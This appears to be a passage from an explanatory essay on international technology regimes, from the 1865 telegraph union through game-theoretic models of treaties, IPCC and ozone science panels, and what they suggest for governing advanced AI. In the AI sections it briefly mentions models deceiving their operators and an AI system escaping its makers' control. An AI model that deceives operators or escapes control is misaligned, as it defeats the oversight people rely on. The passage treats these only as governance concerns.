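# International regimes for technology: how they work, where they fall short, and what they suggest for governing advanced AI

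## Why modern technology led states to build common rules

An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area of international relations, with or without an organisation to run it. Regimes cover radio frequencies, air travel, nuclear material, ozone-destroying chemicals and infectious disease. No world government writes or enforces them. States built most of them because a new technology had created a problem that no state could handle well alone. Since 2023 governments have been arguing over what sort of regime, if any, advanced artificial intelligence needs.

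### The telegraph at the frontier

One of the earliest regimes grew out of the electric telegraph. In the 1840s and 1850s, a message could cross a country in minutes and then stop at the border, because each state ran its own system with its own equipment. *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that descends from the telegraph union, describes an office in Strasbourg that France and the Grand Duchy of Baden shared in 1852, with one clerk from each side. When a telegram came in from Paris, the French clerk copied it onto a special form and handed it to the Baden clerk, who translated it into German and sent it on.

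Tariffs and priority caused as much trouble as language. Each pair of neighbouring states had to agree on prices, technical matters and whose telegrams went first. Prussia alone had signed fifteen such agreements with other German states by the end of the 1840s. Under its treaty of October 1849 with Austria, Austrian telegrams had priority at the shared station on even dates and Prussian telegrams on odd ones. Two regional unions, one around Prussia and Austria and the other around France, then reduced the number of separate agreements. Even so, three similar but not identical conventions were in force by the end of the 1850s, and a single telegram could fall under more than one of them depending on its route.

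France invited the other European states to Paris in March 1865 to agree on a single telegraph treaty. It left out Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs, according to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965). Twenty states signed the treaty on 17 May, founding the International Telegraph Union.

In ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*, the signatories promised to set aside special wires for international traffic and, as far as possible, to join the busiest cities by direct lines that bypassed the offices in between. They adopted the Morse apparatus for those wires, "provisionally". They recognised everyone's right to use the service and undertook to keep messages secret. A telegram sent by a given route between two member countries now cost the same wherever in each country it started or ended,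 with exceptions for the sprawling territories of Russia, Turkey and Prussia. The basic charge covered twenty words, each further ten words added half as much again, and the tariff tables used the French franc throughout. In the preamble, the governments kept their freedom of action over anything that did not concern the service as a whole.

### When nature becomes a matter of choice

Governments chose the telegraph's twenty-word minimum and its tariff in francs. The physics of copper wire required neither, but once the wire existed, governments had to choose some rules. In *International responses to technology* (1975), the American political scientist John Ruggie argued more generally that science and technology were turning "natural constants" such as space, time, sources of energy, climate and genetic structure into objects of social choice. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, who later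 surveyed the field, date the study of international regimes from this article.

Ruggie described a condition that can be called "technological modernity". Earlier generations had to take distance and the weather as given, but a society that can alter them has to decide who may do so, on what terms, and who answers for the damage. Ruggie's most vivid case was weather modification, which governments took seriously in the 1970s. People once attributed drought to God or nature, but if a neighbouring country has been seeding clouds, they can blame that country. Their government may then demand advance notice, compensation or a share in the technique.

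How states respond depends on how their policies affect one another, and Ruggie distinguished five types of this interdependence.

Cognitive interdependence exists when states face something they do not yet understand and would waste effort by studying it separately. For example, governments knew that new fishing technology was changing the size of the catch, but not how, so several set up fisheries commissions to collect data and publish findings. Such commissions are cheap to run and do not commit governments to act on the data.

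Opportunity cost can lead a state to cooperate when it could act alone but would have to give up other aims to do so. Most joint European research on nuclear energy and space began for this reason. Ruggie described a subtler case in INTELSAT, the international satellite telephone system. The United States could have built the system by itself, but an international telephone network is worth little if nobody abroad connects to it. European governments used this need for their participation to gain more control over INTELSAT and to build up a space industry of their own.

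Contingency arises when one state's actions leave others unsure whether they can carry on with their own affairs. Ruggie's main example was the spread of nuclear weapons through civilian nuclear programmes. In such cases, joint action can give states early warning and sometimes limit the danger itself.

Constraint is harsher, since one state's action makes the same action impossible for every other state. Negotiators over the deep seabed faced this in the 1970s, because once a country had appropriated a stretch of ocean floor, no other country could have it. Deprivation is harsher still, because the state that loses out already had a rightful claim. The usual example was long-distance fishing fleets working off other countries' shores. Ruggie thought rain-making might become another example if the amount of moisture in the atmosphere proved to be fixed, which physicists could not determine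 at the time.

How much states will have to give up depends largely on the type of interdependence. They can remedy shared ignorance by compiling common statistics, but a scarce resource such as the seabed needs somebody to allocate it. Advanced AI seems to involve several types at once. Governments have no agreed way to measure what the most capable models can do. Few countries could afford to train such models without sacrificing much else. A model released or stolen in one country may help attackers in any other, which is contingency in Ruggie's sense. AI has no close parallel to the seabed, because one country's use of an algorithm does not use it up, although the chips and electricity it depends on are scarce.

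The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, that modern industry produces hazards along with goods. The gravest of these, he argued, such as radioactive fallout, cross borders and cannot be detected by the senses alone. People then depend on experts even to know that they are at risk, and no government can keep such hazards out by guarding its own border.

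### Treaty, organisation, regime, governance

Four terms recur in this subject, and civil nuclear energy has an instance of each.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The central one here is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. An international organisation is a standing body that states create, usually by treaty, with its own staff and budget. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which was founded in 1957 and now applies the NPT's safeguards.

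The regime is wider than either. The standard definition comes from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" within one field of international relations, whether the parties have spelled them out or merely understand them. Each component has its own meaning:

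- Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. In the nuclear field one such belief is that a civilian programme can be a route to a bomb, and another is that more nuclear-armed states would make the world more dangerous.
- Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations. States without nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty not to turn it to weapons.
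- Rules are specific instructions or prohibitions, such as the duty to declare nuclear material and admit inspectors.
- Decision-making procedures are the ways in which the parties reach and carry out joint choices. The IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, votes on whether to report a state to the UN Security Council.

Global governance is the broadest of the four terms. It covers all the ways cross-border matters are regulated without a world government, including those run by companies and experts. In nuclear energy, it includes the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which power companies review one another's plants, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of specialists whose recommended dose limits many governments write into law.

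Krasner's components help in judging whether a regime is changing, weakening or breaking. A regime can change its rules and remain the same regime, but not its principles or norms. In Krasner's example, spies who pose as diplomats and agents who bug embassies weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but by acting in secret they acknowledge that the norm exists. Krasner counted the seizure of American diplomats by groups with the Iranian government's backing as a challenge to the regime itself.

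A regime in the full sense differs from a temporary bargain because it requires states to give up some immediate gains in the expectation that others will do the same later. Krasner cited fellow political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that both sides in limited wars such as the one in Korea avoided certain targets only out of short-term calculation, and would have stopped holding back when the calculation changed.

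Scholars dispute whether states ever really do this. The British scholar Susan Strange thought the concept of a regime was harmful because it hid the power and interests underneath. She wrote in the same 1982 collection that the arrangements scholars dignify with the word "regime" "are only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. Krasner conceded that most scholars of international relations probably agreed with her.

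The political scientist M.J. Peterson, in E-International Relations' *International Regimes as Concept*, offers a test that eases the dispute somewhat. A regime exists only if states' expectations converge because the states accept common norms and procedures. There is no regime if states act alike out of shared fear or because each separately finds it profitable, or if they sign an agreement that doesn't change their behaviour. On this view, Strange's objection has to be checked case by case. That is difficult because a state that keeps a rule it would have followed anyway looks exactly like one that has restrained itself.

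### Rules by consent

International law has no legislature, and a treaty generally binds only the states that agree to it. Customary law, which grows out of settled state practice, reaches more widely, and the UN Security Council can issue binding orders, a power that states accepted when they joined the United Nations. Still, a state that dislikes a treaty can generally stay out of it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

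The telegraph convention of 1865 shows how carefully governments guard their sovereignty even when the subject is harmless. At the first session, Switzerland proposed that each country should have one vote, however many delegates it had sent, so that the free city of Hamburg counted for as much as Russia. Any change to the service regulations needed the unanimous assent of the national telegraph administrations. Other states could join on request, and a member could leave on a year's notice. Any government could stop a private telegram that looked dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals, provided it told the sender. It could also suspend the international service altogether, for as long as it liked, if it notified the other members.

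Ruggie described the attitude behind such clauses. In his account, states prefer to act alone or in pairs, and they build larger collective arrangements only when they cannot reach their aims otherwise. If an arrangement would burden them more than the problem does, they would rather live with the problem.

The design of a regime can matter as much as the need for it, as the history of weather forecasting shows. From 1873 into the 1950s, governments rejected every proposal for an international institute to collect and analyse observations. Better technology in the 1960s partly explains why they then accepted the World Weather Watch. According to Ruggie, another reason was that the institute would have duplicated the work of at least some national weather services and competed with them for money, whereas the World Weather Watch consisted of those same services, doing some things differently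 under a common plan.

Puchala and Hopkins (1982) argued in *International Regimes* that strong states can impose regimes, and that all regimes favour some members over others. Disadvantaged states may consent only because refusing would leave them worse off, so a legal right to refuse protects a state less if it has no alternative. Puchala and Hopkins's main historical case was European colonialism between 1870 and 1914, in which the imperial powers followed recognisable norms towards one another while the colonised peoples had no say in them. Ruggie noted a milder form of this after the Second World War, when technological superiority let the United States set the agenda for nuclear safeguards, satellite communications and weather observation. Other governments agreed to those regimes, but on terms that the United States had largely shaped.

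### From the telegraph to AI

The table gives the main steps since 1865.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1865 | Twenty states found the International Telegraph Union in Paris |
| 1874–1878 | Postal administrations form a union at Bern, which becomes the Universal Postal Union in 1878 |
| 1906 | A conference in Berlin agrees the first radiotelegraph convention |
| 1919 | The peace settlement creates the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization; a separate convention recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace |
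| 1944–1945 | Governments agree the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and found the United Nations |
| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins work |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1972 | The Stockholm conference puts the environment on the UN's agenda |
| 1985–1987 | The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol address damage to the ozone layer |
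| 1992 | Governments adopt the UN climate convention |
| 2023 | Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks |
| 2024 | The Council of Europe opens the first binding international treaty on AI for signature |
| 2025 | The UN General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI |

The purpose of the arrangements changes as the list goes on. Ruggie sorted regimes into those that help states acquire a capability, those that help them make good use of one they already have, and those that deal with the consequences of its use. The nineteenth-century unions and, for the most part, the 1906 radio conference were of the second kind. The conference also adopted the SOS signal, according to ITU. From the 1950s onwards, more of the entries are of the third kind, a shift Ruggie had noticed by 1975.

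Ruggie also saw that the problems were moving closer to the core of domestic policy. Members of the telegraph union agreed to handle cross-border traffic in a common way, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out products that their own factories made and their own citizens bought. Of the three AI entries, which deal mostly with consequences, only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties.

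### The hope that cooperation would spread

Some of the people who built these arrangements expected them to help prevent war as well as speed up telegrams. Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, the French foreign minister who chaired the 1865 conference, told the delegates that they had met "as a veritable Peace Congress". He reasoned that wars often began in misunderstanding and that the telegraph would remove one cause of such misunderstanding. At the signing a month later he was more guarded, saying that the convention would have no political effect on relations among the governments.

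The best-known version of this larger hope is functionalism, which the Romanian-born political scientist David Mitrany set out in the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany wanted to organise international life around practical needs instead of ideology or grand constitutions, with each task given to a body whose reach fitted it. Rosenboim's *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013) points out that his model was partly the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that managed a river basin across several states. He expected that as such bodies multiplied, people would get used to working together, which would "make frontiers meaningless". Rosenboim stresses that Mitrany had companies in mind as well as governments, and from 1943 he advised the multinational Unilever on international affairs. Anderson's *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998) credits functionalism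 with influencing the drafters of the UN Charter, especially on the specialised agencies.

A later French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, argues that Mitrany overrated common needs and implied that debates among experts could settle political conflicts. Ruggie's 1975 article does not mention Mitrany, but its argument also challenges functionalism. Ruggie accepted that physical facts largely shape cooperation when states want to discover or monitor something, but he argued that political purposes matter more when they want to manage it. The measure that gives the largest fish catch may also put fishermen out of work, and a stricter environmental standard may reduce trade. Scientific facts cannot determine which of these concerns a country should put first, so the choice has to be political. Ruggie, borrowing from his colleague Ernst Haas, called this gap "a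 hole in the technological whole".

Ruggie's evidence included Euratom, the nuclear community that six West European states founded in the late 1950s. Its planners wanted a common research policy to replace national ones, which is close to what functionalists would have recommended. But France was far ahead of its partners in nuclear capability, and the members wanted different things from the project, some of them largely symbolic. By about 1968 the common policy had collapsed and given way to a much looser arrangement in which governments mostly exchanged information.

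Broadening the technical subject to cover everything does not help either. Haas observed that the items on the agenda of the UN conference on the law of the sea had only salt water in common, which did not bring the parties together. In *On Systems and International Regimes*, Haas (1975) examined three proposals for international action on science based on theories of the world as one interlocking system. He found the proposed regimes less acceptable as the theories meant to justify them became more elaborate.

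The telegraph union's history does not fully support either side. Austria and Prussia went to war in June 1866, less than six months after the convention took effect. Prussia annexed Hanover, another signatory, the same year, and fought France in 1870. The union did not prevent the wars or the annexation, but it survived them. Its members met in Vienna in 1868 as planned and gave it a permanent office in Bern.

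Ruggie's case studies suggest why both things can be true. Scientific and technical people tend to set the terms of cooperation while an issue is of low political concern. When senior government officials become involved, they usually redefine the issue in terms of traditional state interests. Telegraph tariffs remained a low-level issue for decades. AI did so only briefly, as heads of government were already discussing it at Bletchley Park in 2023, before states had agreed on how to measure what the models could do.

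## Why some shared problems are harder for states to solve than others

A member of the telegraph union had little to gain from breaking the common rules on equipment, because using equipment that did not match its neighbours' would mostly have cut it off from them. A country that burns more coal than it promised, however, keeps the whole saving and suffers only a small part of the extra warming. This difference explains much of why some international regimes have worked better than others.

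### Common standards and shared costs

In a coordination problem, every party wants to do what the others are doing. For example, ships from different countries can call one another for help by radio only if they listen on the same frequency, and it matters much less which frequency that is. Once states have settled on one, a state that moved to another would leave its own ships unheard, so the agreement needs little policing. States may still quarrel over the choice, since each would prefer a standard that its own factories already meet.

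In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. For example, every state gains if all cut their greenhouse gas emissions, but each gains more if it leaves the cutting to others. States that benefit without contributing are called free riders. Game theorists usually model collective action problems as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

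One way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to ask whether a government would keep an agreement if it were certain that all the others would. It would keep an agreement on radio frequencies, but it would still save money by cheating on an agreement to limit emissions.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) argued that the hard international problems are the many that do not resemble coordination games, because no third party can enforce an agreement between sovereign states. He was objecting to the argument that cooperation is not much of a challenge because many international problems do resemble such games. In slides on the climate negotiations, Barrett (2016) described the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and asked why negotiators did not use it for coordination.

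States can sometimes change a shared problem so that each gains by cooperating when enough others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which set a technical standard for oil tankers. Coastal states had their own reasons to keep substandard tankers out of their ports, and a tanker that few ports admit is a poor investment. As more states adopted the standard, the rest had more reason to follow. Every state would still have liked others to pay for cleaner seas, but adopting the standard had become more like choosing a radio frequency, where states benefit from making the same choice as others.

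### Whose effort counts

Clean seas and a stable climate are public goods, meaning that everyone benefits and nobody can shut anyone else out. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of each party's contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules that matter in practice. Under one, the smallest contribution sets the amount, and under the other, the largest does.

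Suppose three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 toward a shared good. If the good depends on total effort, the world gets 16, and one more unit from any state raises it to 17. If it depends on the weakest link, the world gets 2, and only the state contributing 2 can raise that amount. If it depends on the single best effort, the world gets 9, and the other two efforts add nothing.

*Why Cooperate* (Barrett, 2007) gives examples of three kinds of shared problem. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all states, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Free riding does the most harm in this kind of problem. Polio eradication depends on the weakest link, because a country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one successful attempt. A state with the right rocket might find it worthwhile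 to pay the full cost, although it would prefer that another state did, and several capable states could each wait for another to act.

Weakest-link problems are harder to solve than they look. If every other country has got rid of polio, the last one usually has good reason to do the same, so in theory states need only reassure one another. But *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020), which treats the containment of Covid-19 as a weakest-link problem, reports that laboratory groups often fail to coordinate even when all the players are alike. When countries differ, they face a problem of cooperation as well as coordination. A poor country with more urgent diseases may gain too little from eradication to pay for it, so richer countries have to decide which of them will.

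### Ten states and one treaty

Barrett's model shows how far a treaty can go when a good depends on total effort. Suppose ten identical states can each take some action, such as cutting a pollutant, that costs the state 5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 2. (The 5 and the 2 come from Barrett and Dannenberg, whose own game has five players.) Each action produces a total benefit of 20, but the state that takes it gets only 2, which is less than its cost, so no state acts alone.

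The table gives each state's gain compared with a world in which nobody acts.

| States that act | Gain to each state that acts | Gain to each state that does not | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

The states can also sign a treaty whose members decide together what is best for them as a group. Two members would not act, because each would lose 1. Three would act, because each would gain 1. If one of the three left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0, so all three stay. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gains 6 outside the treaty and would gain only 3 as a member. If a treaty of four did form, any member could gain by leaving, because the other three would still act. The treaty therefore settles at three members,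 and the total gain across all ten states is 45 out of a possible 150. Each of the seven states outside the treaty gains six times as much as each member.

The stable number of members is three in any world of three or more states, so adding states does not help. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from models of this kind that when many countries share a resource, treaties achieve little more than countries would without cooperating. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the same theory to infectious disease. In the models it describes, members reward a state for joining by doing more and punish it for leaving by doing less, which also hurts the remaining members.

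All ten states could sign and threaten to stop together if anyone left. The threat would work if governments believed it, because a leaver would lose its gain of 15. But after one departure, the other nine would each have to give up a gain of 13 to punish a single state, so they would be tempted to renegotiate and overlook the offence. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) generalises this. A punishment deters only if the states that have to inflict it would want to do so when the time came, and the more members a treaty has, the more they hurt themselves by punishing one.

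Barrett also found that the number of states that can sustain full cooperation shrinks as the gains from it grow. If the benefit of each action in the example were 0.55 instead of 2, nine states acting together would each lose a little, so if any one state left, the rest really would stop. All ten therefore stay in, but their combined gain is only 5. Barrett concluded that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when a global agreement "isn't really needed". He also thought that keeping members honest is easier than getting them to join. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a state that has left, so a threat strong enough to keep it in will also keep it honest.

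The model leaves out a great deal, including differences between states and any concern they have about who gains more. Real treaties on total-effort goods often have far more than three members, though many of these treaties may require little beyond what the members would have done anyway.

### Making it costly to stay outside

In the example, a state does better by 3 if it stays out, however many others join, because it saves the cost of 5 and gives up 2 in benefit. A penalty of more than 3 on every outsider would therefore bring in all ten. With all ten in, no state would pay the penalty, and together they would gain the full 150.

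But the members have to impose the penalty, so a state's incentive to join depends on how many others have joined. Suppose members put up trade barriers against outsiders, who retaliate in kind, and trade between any two states is worth 1 to each. With three members, a state that joined would recover its trade with those three but lose its trade with the six still outside. A state does better inside if more than six of the other nine are members, and better outside if fewer than six are. Pollution is still a collective action problem, but the decision to join has become a coordination problem with a good outcome and a bad one.

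The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" along these lines in 2015. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that his analysis assumed all countries had agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They think such a promise is not credible, because retaliation is an outsider's best response and the fear of it is much of what normally restrains tariffs.

They tested the idea with 600 students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. The instructions referred only to red and black cards, not to trade or public goods. Each group first played five rounds in which students chose whether to contribute to a public good, and they kept their gains from trade either way. They then voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing, played five more rounds, and repeated the cycle three times. In some groups, one vote was enough to impose the link.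 In others, it needed three or four votes, depending on the payoffs, and once it passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute.

When trade was worth little compared with the public good, all 20 groups under the one-vote rule tried linking the two, but fewer than half managed to coordinate. Under the stricter rule, only three-quarters tried the link, but those groups succeeded. In 15 of 18 cases under the one-vote rule, groups that had failed either kept failing or gave up on the link. So a treaty that threatens outsiders probably works better if it binds nobody until enough states have signed. The Montreal Protocol on ozone combined this kind of threshold with trade penalties.

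The experiment's participants were students playing for a few euros, who did not have to placate exporters as governments do, and it only covered payoffs at which a trade link could work. Barrett and Dannenberg leave open whether trade is valuable enough for the result to hold for climate change. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack both credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate climate agreements for individual gases.

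### What regimes add, and who supplies them

The states in Barrett's example know one another's costs and can bargain without effort or expense. Real governments can do neither. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) used this fact to explain why governments set up regimes, or standing arrangements, when they could strike a deal each time they needed one.

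Keohane started from a result by the economist Ronald Coase. If the law on liability is clear, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing, parties will reach a mutually beneficial deal without any institution. None of these conditions holds in world politics. Regimes are useful to governments to the extent that they make up for what is missing. Keohane thought they did little to establish legal liability and much more to improve information and reduce the cost of bargaining.

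A regime makes bargaining easier because governments agree once on who meets and by what procedure, then use the same arrangements again. This helps most when many connected questions come up together. A country may be able to cut its industrial tariffs only if others cut their agricultural ones, and it is easier to trade one for the other in the same negotiation. Keohane therefore expected demand for regimes to rise as issues became more numerous and more closely linked.

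Robert Keohane compared the information problem between states to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one may buy nothing, even though both sides could have gained. Governments likewise turn down useful agreements when they cannot tell whether a partner means to keep its word, or could do so in a crisis. Regular reporting helps, as does routine contact between working officials, who learn how their counterparts think. This implies that governments that keep their deliberations closed will find it harder to cooperate, whatever their intentions.

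States have more reason to keep their agreements when they deal with each other repeatedly. A government that deceives its partners in a single transaction may get away with it, but if it deals with them on many linked issues, they can watch it and retaliate on another issue. Barrett similarly argues that a state that breaks one treaty may damage its reputation and have trouble entering others. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) argues that concern for reputation can lead even self-interested governments to follow rules they find inconvenient.

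These mechanisms seem better at holding members to a treaty than at bringing in outsiders. In the example, the seven states that stayed out of the treaty have broken no promise, so their reputation for keeping promises does not suffer.

An older view holds that regimes depend on a dominant power. In a study of the 1930s Depression, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger wrote that for the world economy to be stable "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The ten-state example shows part of the logic. If one state were so large that it gained 6 from its own action, which costs 5, it would act whatever the others did, and they would benefit without contributing. Keohane, who had named this view "the theory of hegemonic stability", accepted that a dominant state also has the resources to organise negotiations and to punish. But he thought the theory was only half an explanation,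 because it covered the supply of regimes and ignored the demand for them.

Keohane raised several problems with the theory. Regimes change more slowly than the balance of power, and some outlast others in the same field. They were also far more extensive in 1982 than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly dominant. American predominance eroded during the 1970s, but the regimes it had sponsored did not immediately collapse. Keohane argued that this was because governments valued the channels of information that had developed around these regimes. He reasoned by analogy with cartels that cooperation needs much better conditions to start than to continue.

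The evidence from that decade is mixed. The fixed exchange rate system broke down in the early 1970s, which fits the older theory, but the trade rules survived. Keohane himself called the evidence inconclusive and said nobody knew how far regimes could make up for a declining leader. If both accounts are partly right, an issue that had no regime while one state was dominant will be harder to organise afterwards than an issue that had one.

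### Dangers with an edge

Some dangers arrive gradually, while others may have a threshold beyond which the damage is sudden. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how such a threshold affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In experiments of this kind, each member of a group has some money to keep or invest in imaginary emission cuts. If the group invests too little to avoid crossing the threshold, every member suffers a large loss.

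Barrett and Dannenberg varied what players knew about a threshold and the consequences of crossing it. When players knew where the threshold lay, fear of crossing it virtually assured collective action. Cooperation held up even when they did not know how bad the consequences would be, but it collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain.

The ten-state example can show why if we add a disaster in which each state loses 10 unless enough states act. Suppose everyone knows that all ten must act. A state that expects the other nine to act will then act too, because staying out would save it 3 but lose it 10. This turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be seven, eight, nine or ten. If nine states are acting, the tenth would reduce the chance of disaster by only 25 percentage points. That is worth 2.5, less than the 3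 it saves by staying out, so it drops out, and the ninth then faces the same calculation. If the number were equally likely to be eight, nine or ten, acting would be worth 3.3, more than the 3 saved by staying out.

In theory, states cooperate when uncertainty about where a threshold lies is small, and stop cooperating when that uncertainty passes a certain level. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near that level, as their theory had predicted. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that players still cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when there is none.

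### Where AI's problems fall

People disagree about how to classify most of the problems that advanced AI raises, and the classification affects what sort of agreement is worth attempting.

Among the problems AI raises, technical standards are the most like sharing radio frequencies. Governments could agree on labels for AI-generated images or common formats for reporting accidents and test results, and a company that sells in forty countries would rather follow one set of rules than forty. But the word "standard" also covers requirements such as months of safety testing before release. A state that exempts its own developers from such testing gives them a head start, so the requirement is a shared burden that invites free riding, even if a standards body wrote it.

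Safety research looks like a single-best-effort good. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators, and the method works on other developers' models, everyone can use it. But progress may instead come from many partial findings, in which case total effort matters and each state is tempted to leave the funding to others. Some safety techniques also make models more useful to customers, and a developer may keep those to itself. If a method is expensive to apply, the protection depends on the developers least willing to pay for it.

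Misuse has the structure of a weakest-link problem, since strict controls in most countries lose much of their value once one state lets a developer publish a dangerous model. But defences such as repaired software and disease surveillance add up across countries, so they are closer to total-effort goods. The comparison with polio may also suggest the wrong remedy. The weakest link in polio eradication is often a poor country that others can pay and help. Few countries can train the most capable AI models, so the least careful of them may well be rich and powerful, and other states would then have little to offer it.

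The race between developers, and between the states behind them, is the most disputed case. Each competitor might prefer that all of them slow down for testing, but prefer even more to keep going while the others slow down. That would make the race a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett's *Why cooperate* devotes a chapter to problems of this sort, which it calls mutual restraint, where states must agree on what not to do. The small number of leading states favours an agreement, since reciprocity works best between a few parties that deal with one another often. But states in a race care about being ahead, unlike the ten states in Barrett's example, so an agreement that benefits both rivals may still fail if one of them expects to benefit less.

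Others think the leading states would hold back if each could be sure that its rivals would too, because an AI system that escaped its makers' control would be a disaster for the winner as well. If they are right, the race is a coordination problem, and the parties mainly lack assurance. The two sides disagree largely about how likely such a disaster is and who would suffer from it. Even governments that took the danger seriously would not know at what level of capability it begins, and this kind of uncertainty made cooperation fail in the threshold experiments. If those results carry over, the chances of restraint depend partly on how precisely scientists can identify that level.

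## Agreeing on the facts: international scientific panels

Scientific findings about where a danger begins help states agree on restraint only if rival governments believe them, and rivals may suspect the motives of a government that announces a danger level on its own. Several regimes therefore include a panel of scientists from many countries who review the research and report jointly on what it supports. The panels differ most in how much control governments have over the text of the reports.

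### One climate assessment from mandate to use

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it now has close to 200 member governments. It assesses existing research and does none of its own. Its sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, shows how this works.

The governments opened the cycle in October 2015 by electing a Bureau, the group of scientists who direct the work. Experts then drafted chapter outlines for the reports. The governments approved these in September 2017, which settled what questions the authors would answer. Governments and observer organisations nominated more than 2,800 people, and the Bureau picked 721 of them as authors and review editors, looking for competence and a spread of regions and scientific views. The IPCC does not pay its authors, who keep their jobs.

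For the volume on physical science, 234 authors wrote several drafts. Outside experts commented on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors had to respond to each of the roughly 78,000 comments, and review editors checked that they had. The authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021.

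Government delegates then spent two weeks online in July and August 2021 going through the summary line by line with the lead authors. Any delegation could ask for a change, but the authors could reject wording they judged inconsistent with the chapters. Small groups worked on disputed sentences, and each sentence needed consensus to pass. Governments accept the chapters as a whole rather than approving each line.

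The results reached negotiators through the UN climate treaty. A later volume, which governments approved in April 2022, found that in scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C, global greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. In December 2023, eight years after the cycle began, governments meeting in Dubai wrote that figure into their first formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

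### What approval gains and what it costs

A government that has approved an IPCC summary will find it awkward to dispute the science afterwards. Large oil exporters were among the governments that agreed to call human influence on warming "unequivocal" in the 2021 summary. Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but a panel cut off from governments may produce findings that no policymaker uses. In his account, the IPCC manages this by having governments set the questions and approve the summary, while experts assess the evidence and write the drafts.

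Approval helps secure governments' acceptance of a panel's findings, but it does not guarantee their continued support for the findings or the panel. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

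The obvious drawback of government approval is that it is slow. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and disputes now begin before drafting does. At several sessions in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the reports of the seventh cycle should appear. Some wanted them in time for the next review under the Paris Agreement, in 2028, and others resisted.

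Approval also changes the content. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on cutting emissions. Some governments feared that the categories would be used in negotiations over who should cut. The economist Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained publicly that many delegates editing the text also negotiated for their countries at the climate talks. The figures stayed in the full report, but few ministers read beyond the summary.

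### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, obliges its member states to review their controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels before each review. The three panels cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss on health and ecosystems, and the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

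Governments help choose the panels' leading members and set their questions, but they do not approve the reports line by line. They can accept this because they control the decisions that follow. For example, a country that wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide after its phase-out date had to submit a request. A committee of the technology panel examined whether farmers had a workable alternative and recommended how much to allow. The member states then decided, and they could depart from the recommendation.

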